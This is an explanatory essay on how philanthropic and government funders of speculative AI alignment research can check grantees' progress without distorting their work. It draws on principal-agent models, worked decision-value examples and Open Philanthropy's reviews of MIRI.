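# How funders of speculative AI safety research can monitor progress without distorting it

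## What a funder can and cannot see in speculative safety research

Monitoring a research grant means checking on the funded work, either while it is under way or after it ends. This is routine for much applied research, because the funder can ask whether the prototype runs or the trial has enrolled its patients. It is much harder for speculative research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), where good work may produce nothing a funder can see for a year or more.

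Suppose a funder pays two mathematicians for two years to find conditions under which a way of training AI systems will reliably produce honest ones. After a year they have published nothing. They may have spent the year discarding wrong definitions and be weeks away from a theorem. The problem may have no solution, or they may have drifted on to other work. The funder can see the payroll, any talks, and whatever drafts the pair choose to send, but it can't tell from these which explanation is right or how close the pair are to a proof.

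Economists call part of this difficulty hidden action, meaning that one party cannot observe what the other does. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes the same problem in science funding generally, where a grantmaker who sees no publication cannot tell bad luck from a lack of work. Researchers also learn things that the funder does not. In one model the paper reviews, a researcher who works without success grows steadily more doubtful that the project is feasible, and nothing obliges the researcher to tell the funder.

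### Who pays for alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and how to keep them under human control as they grow more capable. Most of the grant money comes from philanthropy. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Alignment research gets only part of these sums. Figures for the other large donors are rougher. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, estimates that in 2026 Longview Philanthropy will direct about $350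 million to AI safety, the OpenAI Foundation $250 million and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic $100 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives a best guess of under $5 billion for all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026.

Governments spend less. The best-known public programme is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with partners from several countries. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, 60 awards in the first round and £27 million in total funding. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Applications have closed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

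AI companies also fund outside researchers. OpenAI contributed a $7.5 million grant (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies the grant partly as a way to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working as models improve. Other company schemes are small and practical. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits of up to $50,000 for work on open-weight models (models that anyone can download).

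### What makes some of it speculative

Much of this money goes to high-variance projects, which will probably produce little but have a small chance of a very valuable result. Some researchers say so openly. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by staff from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, described its programme at launch as a set of theoretical and empirical bets "all of which could fail". Its founders knew of no single approach that was highly likely to succeed. They also wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how the leading developers train their models.

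A successful grant can take years to show results. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, describes a $250,000 grant that Coefficient Giving made in 2019 to a summer programme that students were running as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows, so a check after twelve months would have found very little. The programme, now called MATS, trains around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. However, MATS is a training programme, not a research project, and Hazell chose it because it succeeded. He doesn't say how many small grants from the same years achieved nothing.

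The main problem is that nobody has an agreed measure of progress. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system will act against its makers' intentions once it is in use, but they cannot safely release a dangerous system to find out. They instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to be systematically wrong in some of these judgements, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the ether. Their paper is mainly about AI systems that do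 research, but they apply this part of the argument to human researchers too. If they are right, a funder cannot solve the problem just by hiring better reviewers.

Other alignment research is legible, meaning that an outsider can easily see and count its progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that worked on ten specific failures in language models, and it scores their methods with public benchmarks and automated auditing tools. A funder could follow such a project on a chart. The paper warns, however, that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A funder who supports both kinds of project will know much more about the legible one, regardless of which is more valuable.

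### Four ways to monitor

| Kind of monitoring | Who observes | When | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reporting | The researchers, who send the funder a short account of their work | Infrequently, for example once a year | No payment |
| Milestone reporting | The researchers report, and the funder compares the work with targets that both agreed in advance | On set dates or when a target falls due | Often the next payment, or whether the project continues |
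| Embedded observation | Someone from the funder, or acting for it, who follows the work from inside through meetings, records or a place in the team | Throughout the project | Whatever the funder lets that person decide, from nothing to stopping the work |
| Retrospective evaluation | The funder or outside reviewers | After the grant has ended | Nothing in the finished grant, but perhaps the next one |

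Real grants mix these. Hazell lists making the second half of a grant conditional on milestones among a grantmaker's ordinary tools. The Alignment Project offers its grantees an expert from the Institute to discuss ideas with throughout the project. The Institute presents this as support, but it also gives the funder something close to an inside view. Conditions need not concern findings. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on the need for computing power, so the founders can earn the second part without proving anything by a set date.

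Staff time limits how closely a funder can monitor its grantees. Hazell guesses, with low confidence, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. At $1 billion a year, each would handle about $17 million to $33 million in grants, leaving few hours to sit in on a grantee's meetings.

### How checking changes the work

Monitoring distorts research when it changes what researchers do in a way that makes the research less valuable. The standard explanation comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which starts from a dispute over paying schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. The paper's model shows when opponents are right that teachers will drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covers.

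Their formal example is a building contractor whose punctuality the client can measure and whose care the client cannot. It carries over to a research grant with little change. A researcher spends *d* hours a week on deep work, such as looking for the right definition, and *m* hours on legible work, such as benchmark runs and workshop papers. The personal cost of working depends only on the total, *d* + *m*, so an hour is equally tiring wherever it goes. The funder sees a noisy score *x* that rises with *m* and reveals nothing about *d*. It pays

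*αx* + *β*,

where *β* is a fixed sum and *α* is the reward for each point of the score. The project's value to the funder is *B*(*d*, *m*), and *B*(0, *m*) = 0. In other words, legible work with no deep work behind it is worth nothing.

If the funder sets *α* above zero, an extra hour of work raises the researcher's expected pay only if it is spent on legible work. Since legible and deep work are equally tiring, the researcher gains by moving hours from deep to legible work until *d* reaches zero, however small the reward.

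The outcome is different when *α* = 0, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like work up to a point and need a reward only to go beyond it. A researcher on a fixed sum therefore works up to that point and doesn't mind how their hours are divided, so they are willing to divide them as the funder would like.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher is happy to work 40 hours a week and the project's value is *d* × (20 + *m*), where *d* is hours of deep work and *m* is hours of legible work. If the funder pays a fixed sum, the best split is 30 hours of deep work and 10 of legible work, which gives a value of 30 × (20 + 10) = 900. If the funder adds a reward that draws the researcher into working 45 hours, all of them legible, the value falls to 0 × (20 + 45) = 0. The project nevertheless appears to be doing better, because the hours the funder can measure have risen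 from 10 to 45.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that under these conditions the best contract of this form has *α* = 0, a fixed payment with no incentive. The only reason is that an important task goes unmeasured, so the result holds even if the worker is indifferent to risk. Earlier theorists had attributed weak incentives to employees' dislike of uncertain pay.

The result is stark because the two kinds of work compete for the same hours. In a more general version of the model, the numerator of the formula for the best *α* is

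*B<sub>m</sub>* − *B<sub>d</sub>* × (*C<sub>dm</sub>* / *C<sub>dd</sub>*).

*B<sub>m</sub>* and *B<sub>d</sub>* are the values of a little more legible work and a little more deep work, respectively. *C<sub>dm</sub>* measures how much harder extra legible work makes deep work for the researcher, and *C<sub>dd</sub>* measures how quickly deep work gets harder as the researcher does more of it. If the two kinds of work compete, *C<sub>dm</sub>* is positive and the best reward for legible work shrinks, and can even fall below zero. If they help each other, *C<sub>dm</sub>* is negative and the funder should reward legible work more strongly. The best reward therefore depends heavily on whether writing up a half-finished argument helps a theorist find the flaw in it or only takes up time. For some projects writing will help, and in those cases it is useful to request a written draft.

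Few funders pay by the paper, but Carnehl and colleagues point out that a funder can come close to performance pay by making future grants depend on past results. A researcher who believes that renewal depends on the number of papers faces a positive *α*, whatever the terms of the grant agreement. Journals and hiring committees also reward visible output, so a funder who asks for nothing removes only its own share of the pressure.

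The assumption about motivation is also open to doubt. It seems fair for people who chose to work on an obscure theoretical problem, but less so for someone who took the grant because it was available. A fixed payment won't produce deep work from a researcher who would do none unprompted. Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence also comes from business. Electronics firms, for instance, tended to use their own sales staff rather than independent agents on commission where they found individual sales hard to measure. That fits the theory, but we can infer little from it about how large the effect is among mathematicians.

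A funder can also get round the problem while keeping some incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer does best to put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with strong incentives only for the first. A funder could pay for a software tool under one grant with firm targets, and for the theory behind it under a second grant with no targets, if different people do the work under each grant.

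### Harms that are not distortion

If a quarterly report takes a researcher two days, that is eight days a year, or just under 4% of a working year of 220 days. Paperwork can take much longer than this. Carnehl and colleagues cite a survey in which astronomers spent an average of 116 hours writing a single grant application. A funder can measure and reduce this time, but shortening a form does not reduce the distortion it causes. A ten-minute questionnaire about only the number of papers can still redirect a year of work if the researcher thinks that renewal depends on the answer.

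A different loss occurs before the grant begins, when researchers choose a safer project because they expect the funder to want early results. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model of this choice by the economist Gustavo Manso, in which a researcher picks between a safe project and a riskier one. If the funder rewards early success highly, the researcher picks the safe project. To encourage the riskier one, the funder has to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. The researcher may carry out the safe project honestly and well, without neglecting deep work for legible work, so monitoring during the grant will find nothing wrong.

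Reviewers can push the same way. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) argue in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) disfavours risky proposals, in part because its reviewers rely on preliminary findings. Scientists who studied protein structures had a saying, "No crystal, no grant". One study they cite found more hits and more flops among Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators than among comparable NIH grantees, though they note that selection, longer grants or the lack of demand for early results could each explain the difference. They call the evidence indirect because it relies on proxies for risk and because outside researchers can study only the proposals that NIH funded. Nobody has data on the bold projects that scientists thought of but never wrote up.

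## Deciding what a progress check is for and whether it is worth having

Progress checks take time and can distort the work, so a funder should know what it wants from a check before asking for one. Funders usually have four purposes, each of which requires different information: preventing misuse of the money, helping the team, deciding whether to continue, and learning how to fund better.

### Four purposes

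To prevent misuse, a funder needs accounts, payroll records and some evidence that the researchers are working on the agreed subject, but it doesn't need to know how close they are to a theorem. US tax law requires private foundations to do roughly this for some of their grants, and calls it "expenditure responsibility". The IRS's *Grants by private foundations* defines the term as making all reasonable efforts to see that the grantee spends the money only on the grant's purpose, and to obtain full reports on the spending. The grantee also has to describe its progress, but the IRS lets the foundation rely on the grantee's own records. If a report fails to arrive, the foundation must withhold further payments until it does or risk having the grant taxed, but there is no such penalty for disappointing results.

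To help the team, a funder needs to hear about problems, such as a lemma that fails or an experiment that nobody can repeat, early enough for someone to act on them. The best way to hear about them is through frequent, informal conversation between the team and a person who knows the subject. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants*, for example, offers teams access to models and support for up to six months, with check-ins scheduled around each project.

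A funder deciding whether to continue a grant needs to estimate the project's chance of success from here, the value of success, and the remaining cost. It needs these estimates only when it has a real choice to make, which may be once in the life of the grant.

Learning how to fund better takes much longer, because the funder has to compare the results of many grants, including the failures, with its reasons for making them, and those results often take years to arrive. One project's midpoint report adds little to that comparison.

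*Measuring research*, a guide to research evaluation (Guthrie, Wamae and colleagues, 2013), divides the purposes differently, into advocacy, accountability, analysis and allocation. According to Research to Action (2024), the guide also sorts evaluation tools into two groups. Formative tools are flexible and can handle work that crosses disciplines, while summative tools suit frequent use over long periods and need no interpretation. RAND, which published the guide, says that evaluators whose needs span both groups have to use more than one method.

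### Why one report serves them badly

Many public funders use one report for nearly everything. *Monitoring and reporting program performance*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires recipients of federal grants to compare their accomplishments with the award's objectives and explain any goals they missed. If a serious problem arises between reports, they must also describe how they plan to fix it and any help they need. Another section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) directs agencies to design these reports so that they also supply evidence for decisions about programmes. A researcher who reports being stuck is therefore admitting it to people who may decide on the next grant. The rules normally limit agencies to four performance reports a year and let them waive any they don't need.

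The UK's Alignment Project combines purposes too. According to its guidance for applicants, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays grants monthly in arrears, provided that grantees submit milestone-based reports. When AISI announced monthly payment to applicants, the only reason it gave was that smaller organisations could not easily wait until the end of a project for their money. But a team now has to report on milestones to get its next monthly payment, whatever else AISI wants to use the report for.

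The sharpest conflict is between using a check to help the team and using it to decide on funding, because the team has to be candid to get help but may lose its funding if it is. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, model an investor who can abandon a project partway through, which gives the entrepreneur an incentive to make short-term results look better than they are. *Whither Performance Appraisal* describes a similar conflict in staff appraisal. It calls the manager's roles of counsellor and judge "inherently incompatible", since employees find feedback useful when it comes from a counsellor, but the same manager also sets their pay.

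Monitoring researchers more closely doesn't necessarily help. *The wrong kind of transparency* (Prat, 2002) models an expert who wants to appear capable. In this model, an employer who sees more of the expert's actions, rather than their consequences, can end up worse off because the expert starts to conform. Similarly, a theorist might drop an odd-looking approach if the person sitting in on meetings also votes on renewing the grant.

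These are models and analogies, and the evidence is mixed. *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) finds that total manipulation over two rounds of short-term funding can be higher or lower than under long-term funding. A funder that pays everything up front therefore can't assume that grantees will report honestly.

Foreign aid offers some direct evidence about accountability and learning. For *Confronting the Contradiction*, Reinertsen, Bjørkdahl and McNeill (2017) interviewed senior evaluation managers in Sweden and Norway and read a small sample of evaluation reports. The reports could clearly serve accountability, but they contributed much less to learning. Outside consultants learned the most but weren't responsible for applying the lessons, and few people inside the agencies had time to read the reports. *Exploding the myth of incompatibility between accountability and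 learning* (Guijt, 2010) rejects the opposition between them, arguing that nobody can understand effectiveness without both. That seems right about the facts, since accurate accounts also show what research costs, but researchers still have a reason to hide a failure from someone who may punish it.

A funder with enough staff can send the accounts to one person, have another advise the team in confidence, and decide whether to continue the grant only on a few fixed dates. A funder with one grantmaker can only promise not to use what the team says in conversation against it, and the team may not believe that promise.

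### A worked example

A check meant to inform the decision to continue is worth having only if its result could change that decision. In an invented example, a project at its midpoint has a 10% chance of success, success is worth 20 units to the funder, and the second half will cost 1 unit. The money already spent on the first half doesn't enter the calculation. The project has a midpoint target, which is met by 80% of projects that will succeed and 50% of those that will fail.

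Among 1,000 such projects, 100 would succeed, and 80 of those meet the target while 20 miss it. Of the 900 that would fail, 450 meet it and 450 miss it. The funder therefore sees 530 hits and 470 misses. The chance of success is 80/530, or about 15.1%, after a hit and 20/470, or about 4.3%, after a miss.

If the funder pays for the second half of every project, it spends 1,000 units and gets 100 successes worth 2,000, a net gain of 1,000 units, or 1.0 per project. If it stops every project that misses the target, it spends 530 units and gets 80 successes worth 1,600, a net gain of 1,070 units, or 1.07 per project. The difference of 0.07 per project is the check's decision value, which is the expected gain from letting its result change what the funder does.

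The gain is small because 20 of the projects that missed the target would have succeeded. These false stops make up a fifth of all the successes, and the funder will never find out which projects they were. Stopping 470 projects saves 470 units, but the false stops lose prizes worth 400.

In symbols, let *p* be the chance of success, *V* the prize and *c* the cost of the second half. Let *h* be the share of eventual successes that meet the target and *f* the share of eventual failures that meet it. Always continuing is worth

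*pV* − *c*,

and stopping after a miss is worth

*phV* − *c*[*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Subtracting the first from the second gives

*c*[*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)] − *p*(1 − *h*)*V*.

The square brackets contain the chance of a miss, so the first term is the money saved by stopping. The second term is the value lost to false stops. In the example, the result is 0.47 − 0.40 = 0.07. If the result is negative, the funder should ignore a miss, and the decision value is zero.

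The check also has to gain more time than it takes. If the second half is one researcher's year of 220 working days, 0.07 units is about 15 days. The time the researcher spends preparing the report and the funder spends assessing it reduces that gain.

### Adding distortion

So far the target has only revealed information. Suppose that researchers also change their work to meet it, as the two-task model predicts, and the chance of success falls from 10% to 8%. If the hit rates stay the same, stopping after a miss is now worth

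0.08 × 0.8 × 20 − (0.08 × 0.8 + 0.92 × 0.5) = 1.28 − 0.524 ≈ 0.76.

The funder would have done better to set no target and pay for every second half, which was worth 1.0.

A much smaller fall would cancel the gain. With the other numbers unchanged, stopping after a miss is worth 15.7*p* − 0.5, which equals 1.0 when *p* is roughly 9.55%. If the target ruins five of the 100 projects that would have succeeded among the 1,000, the check does net harm.

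A funder could easily overlook this. Once the chance of success has fallen to 8%, always continuing is worth only 0.6, so stopping after a miss appears to add 0.16, more than twice the decision value without distortion. If the funder looks only at projects already working under the target, the check will seem useful, partly because the target has made the projects worse.

Researchers can also make the signal less reliable without harming the research. Cornelli and Yosha's model suggests that failing teams might learn to make their results look better than they are. If this raised the share of failing teams that meet the target from 50% to 58%, the gain from the check would disappear, even if the chance of success were still 10% and good projects met the target as often as before.

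Targets can also help. If a deadline got some drifting teams to refocus and raised the chance of success to 11%, stopping after a miss would be worth about 1.23. The funder has to judge which effect is more likely for the team. In this example, an error of half a percentage point in the chance of success can reverse the answer.

### Prize, cost and reliability

If the prize is 100 units instead of 20, always continuing is worth 9.0, while stopping after a missed target is worth only 7.47. After a miss, the project still has a 4.3% chance of winning 100 units, which is an expected prize of about 4.3 for a cost of 1. The funder should therefore pay for the second half whether or not the project meets its target, so the check has no decision value. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, reach the same conclusion about start-ups and call a test a waste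 of resources if it "changes no decision".

The funder can test for this by calculating the break-even chance of success, *c*/*V*, at which the second half is just worth its cost. This is 5% when the prize is 20 units and 1% when it is 100. A check has decision value only if the break-even chance lies between the chances of success after a miss and after a hit, here 4.3% and 15.1%. That happens when the prize is between about 6.6 and 23.5 times the cost of the second half. Below that range, the funder should stop even after a hit. The check is most useful when the prize is 10 units, with a decision value of 0.27, because without it the funder would have no reason to prefer stopping or continuing.

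The calculation is quicker for projects with a small chance of success. In the example, a miss multiplies the odds of success by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*) = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, whatever the odds were before, so such a project loses about 60% of its expected prize. It is still worth continuing if the expected prize before the miss was more than 2.5 times the remaining cost. The calculation gives nearly the same answer for a 1% chance of winning 200 units as for a 10% chance of winning 20, so high variance alone does not make a project a bad candidate for a check.

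More reliable signals are worth more. The table keeps the chance of success at 10% and the cost at 1.

| Eventual successes that meet the target | Eventual failures that meet the target | Chance of success after a miss | Decision value if the prize is 20 | Decision value if the prize is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 6.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 4.3% | 0.07 | 0 |
| 80% | 30% | 3.1% | 0.25 | 0 |
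| 95% | 50% | 1.1% | 0.355 | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.7% | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the prize is large, the most important property of a target is that good projects almost never miss it. If the prize is 100 and half of the failures meet the target, a miss justifies stopping only if more than 95% of eventual successes meet it. A funder who wants to use a target to decide when to stop should choose one that nearly any successful project would have reached by the time of the check, even if many failing projects reach it too.

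In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's own example, a start-up needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so an investor would lose $1 million on average. A very informative early experiment has a 10% chance of showing that the start-up's real chance of success is 10%, and otherwise shows that it is zero. After good news, the average profit is $89 million, so a 10% chance of good news justifies spending up to $8.9 million on the experiment. The check makes a bad investment worthwhile because bad news is conclusive and the investor can walk away before spending the $11 million.

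Few signs of progress in speculative alignment research are likely to be that decisive, since experts often disagree about what a result means. Investors also find early judgement hard. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite a study of one successful venture capital firm in which the partners' scores at first investment correlated at only 0.1 with the eventual results. The partners gave these scores before the start-ups had done much with the money, so the scores do not show how reliable a midpoint check would be, but they do suggest that a funder should not rely on its initial confidence.

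A costly second half can also make a check worthwhile. If the prize is 100 and the second half costs 5 units instead of 1, the break-even chance returns to 5%, and stopping after a miss gains 0.35. The policies of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that encourages speculative projects, fit this pattern. Under its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), the institute typically pays a grant as one lump sum, but may pay for larger projects over several years in stages that depend on earlier milestones. Its *Secure AI Grant* has similar terms for longer or more expensive work.

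The cost of continuing should include what the money could do elsewhere. If a funder's next-best grant would produce 2 units of value for each unit spent, spending 1 unit on the second half of the original project gives up 2 units of value. Stopping after a miss then gains 0.54 instead of 0.07. A funder with many good applicants and little money therefore has more reason to check than one that struggles to spend its budget.

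### What the calculation leaves out

The example gives the funder only one chance to stop. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) studies projects that a funder can review continuously and that pay off only if completed. In its model, when the final benefit is more uncertain, it is worth continuing at a lower expected benefit, because the next stage may bring very good news and the funder can stop if it doesn't. Continuing can be right even when the expected benefit is below zero, if the standard deviation of the benefit is more than about 1.25 times the cost of finishing.

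The same reasoning can justify continuing a project that misses its target in the original example. Its expected prize is about 0.85, less than the 1 unit needed to finish. But suppose that spending the first 0.5 would show for certain whether the project will work. The funder would then pay the other 0.5 in only 4.3% of cases. The average total would be about 0.52, which is less than the expected prize, so the funder should continue.

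Checks can also affect effort. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Ian Ball and Jan Knoepfle in which a funder pays for inspections that reveal whether a researcher has been working, and does best to hold them at fixed intervals. Such inspections can be useful even if the funder would never stop an honest project for lack of results. However, their purpose is to prevent misuse, and they require evidence of work rather than a target for findings. In another model that Carnehl and colleagues discuss, threatening to withhold future grants motivates only researchers who expect to have more ideas worth funding.

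Finally, the right to stop affects which projects a funder is willing to start. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that entrepreneurs may avoid investors known for closing projects quickly, but that investors who promise not to tend to choose less experimental projects. Suppose the first half of the original project also costs 1 unit. If the funder always pays for both halves, it spends 2 units for an expected prize of 2 and gains nothing. If it can stop after a miss, and the target causes no distortion, the project is worth 0.07 units at the start.

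## Choosing signs of progress for an alignment project

A target is informative only if promising projects meet it more often than stalled ones. In practice, the funder has to guess those rates from arguments and a few well-documented cases. It helps to ask whether a team that had learned nothing all year could still meet the target. Such a team could publish a paper, but it would struggle to find a counterexample that convinces an outside mathematician.

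| Kind of project | Signs that usually require progress | Signs that a stalled project can also produce |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | A precise question in place of a vague one; a proof or counterexample that rules out an approach; a solution to a problem that was public beforehand | Paper counts; new definitions that lead nowhere; small variations on old theorems |
| Experiments on models | Results that the team predicted in writing; a narrower question after a surprise; an effect that other teams can repeat on other models | Benchmark gains; striking demonstrations; correlations that nobody predicted |
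| Tools and datasets | Unprompted use by people outside the team; evidence that a dataset measures what it is meant to | Number of features or examples; downloads; a well-attended launch |

### Mathematical theory

A theorem may be years away, so a funder of theory mostly has to judge progress by whether researchers are asking better questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to alignment theory in 2013, calls this kind of progress "deconfusion". MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) gives the example of infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700. Students today can avoid their mistakes because later mathematicians worked out the concepts and passed them on.

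Deconfusion is hard to see afterwards because a clear statement about a once-confusing subject usually sounds obvious, as Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, writes in the same post. He apologises for papers in which he failed to explain what had confused him. To make deconfusion easier to see, a funder can ask the team at the start of the grant to write a page on what it cannot yet define or state. A year later the team writes the page again, and someone who knows the field compares the two.

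A failed approach can also count as progress, even without a paper, if the team can show why it failed. Suppose the two mathematicians studying honest AI systems give up on one family of conditions. The funder learns little about how they spent the year if they say only that the approach looked unpromising. But they might describe a system that meets every condition in the family and still lies once it is in use. Another mathematician can then check the example, and nobody else needs to try that approach.

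Solving an older problem is also good evidence, because the team could not have tailored the problem to fit its result. Soares reports that while working on MIRI's newer ideas, he stumbled on a solution to a problem from its earlier, published agenda. But he promised a paper only "eventually", and until other people can read the solution, a funder has only his word.

Donors have often relied on papers because papers are what they can see. *2017 ai risk literature review and charity*, a guide for people choosing where to donate, gave more attention to published articles than to blog posts and conferences. Its author also asked the more useful question of whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written the same paper. Citations have similar problems. *TastyBench*, a test of AI models' research judgement, measures a paper's quality by how quickly it gathers citations, but its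 creators suspect this proxy is flawed.

### Experiments on models

An experimental team can try many things and report whichever one came out well. If it makes 50 independent comparisons where there is no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a finding, the team has a 92% chance of at least one false finding (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>).

Written predictions guard against this. Before each main experiment, the team writes a dated note of what it expects to see and how confident it is. *rTaste* (2026) describes a similar test in which AI agents read a new paper, propose five cheap experiments and predict the results.

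Tying renewal to the accuracy of the predictions would be a mistake, because the team could then predict only what it already knows, such as that a larger model will do better on an exam. A funder learns more from how the team responded to a surprising result. In a promising project the team changes its plan or narrows its question, while in a stalled one it explains the result away and runs the next planned experiment.

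Demonstrations are harder to judge. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI system's behaviour from its internal workings, produces many of them. *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* (2026) reports the policy researcher Stephen Casper's view that this is one of the least effective ways to pursue safety. The post caricatures the typical paper as finding a correlation, or a "cheating direction" inside a particular model. This is one critic's view, but it gives funders a reason to ask what anyone can now do with a finding. A team has more than a demonstration if it can use the internal pattern to predict which new models will cheat, and does so better than someone who only tests their behaviour.

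In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) argues that job and funding incentives discourage ambition in AI safety, and thanks researchers whose risky projects came to nothing. Buck, a commenter, replies that interpretability researchers should have been more careful in what they claimed about progress towards ambitious goals. They can both be right, because a funder who tolerates failure still needs to know when a project has failed.

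Whether a benchmark gain is progress depends on the project's aim. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes "number-go-up tasks", which have a numerical result that anyone can verify, such as making a model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards. If the aim is to raise that number, a higher number is progress unless the team tuned its method to the test. The post notes that other questions are harder to put in this form, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A team studying that question can raise its benchmark score without getting closer to an answer.

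### Tools and datasets

The best sign of progress on a tool is that people outside the team use it without being asked. Download counts are a weak substitute, since many people download software and never run it. A tool for a small field may have only three users and still be worth the grant, so the funder should get the users' names from the team and ask one of them what the tool let them do.

Reuse takes time, and before then a funder can look at how carefully the team tested its own product. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a dataset of experts' preferences between AI safety research proposals. At one stage the dataset had 166 pairs of proposals, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. A funder counting examples would have seen the dataset shrink by 45%, although the change improved it by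 making it less dependent on opinions about one proposal. The team also compared the preferences with those of other researchers and reported how often they disagreed.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI

In 2016 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had to decide how much to give MIRI. It found MIRI's theoretical work so hard to judge that it set up a special review. It asked for five of MIRI's best papers or results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff so that it could see what an extra hire might contribute. Two of its four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day.

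Open Philanthropy considered whether MIRI was making progress separately from whether that progress would matter. Its advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. Reviewers found the progress itself "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

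Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave the money partly because it was unsure of its own assessment of MIRI's research. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. This prediction was convenient for MIRI, because it meant poor reviews couldn't count against it, but it may also have been true. For illustration, suppose 10% of worthwhile research agendas and 2% of worthless ones would get an enthusiastic review. An enthusiastic review would then multiply the odds that an agenda is worthwhile by 0.10/0.02 = 5, while a lukewarm review would multiply them by 0.90/0.98,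 or about 0.92, which hardly changes them.

The fifth result, on "logical induction", did not get a full review; only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing it presented in person. Logical induction is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, a person who has not calculated the thousandth digit of pi might give a 10% chance that it is a 7, and MIRI wanted a general theory of such guesses. MIRI considered the result more impressive than its older work but had not written it up, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

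A year later this result changed the decision. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains a grant of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was that one machine learning researcher, whom the field regarded as outstanding and who was interested in AI safety, had reviewed the logical induction work very positively. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the same explanation. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

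On balance, its advisers' opinions still left the funder sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but it had become more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. That chance is the right thing to assess in a high-variance project. If the potential benefit is large enough, the support of one well-informed enthusiast can justify a grant that the average reviewer would reject.

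A funder is also more likely to find an enthusiast if it asks more reviewers. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of liking a worthless project, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of eight will like it is 57%. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had previously been unable to find anyone with the same qualifications who was comparably excited, but it didn't say how many people it had asked. A funder should record that number along with the reviews.

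### When the research stays unpublished

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its new results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them. It said that some insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that it is hard to know in advance which ones would. It also said that explaining half-formed ideas took time away from research. Its researchers reported that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew the ideas would stay private.

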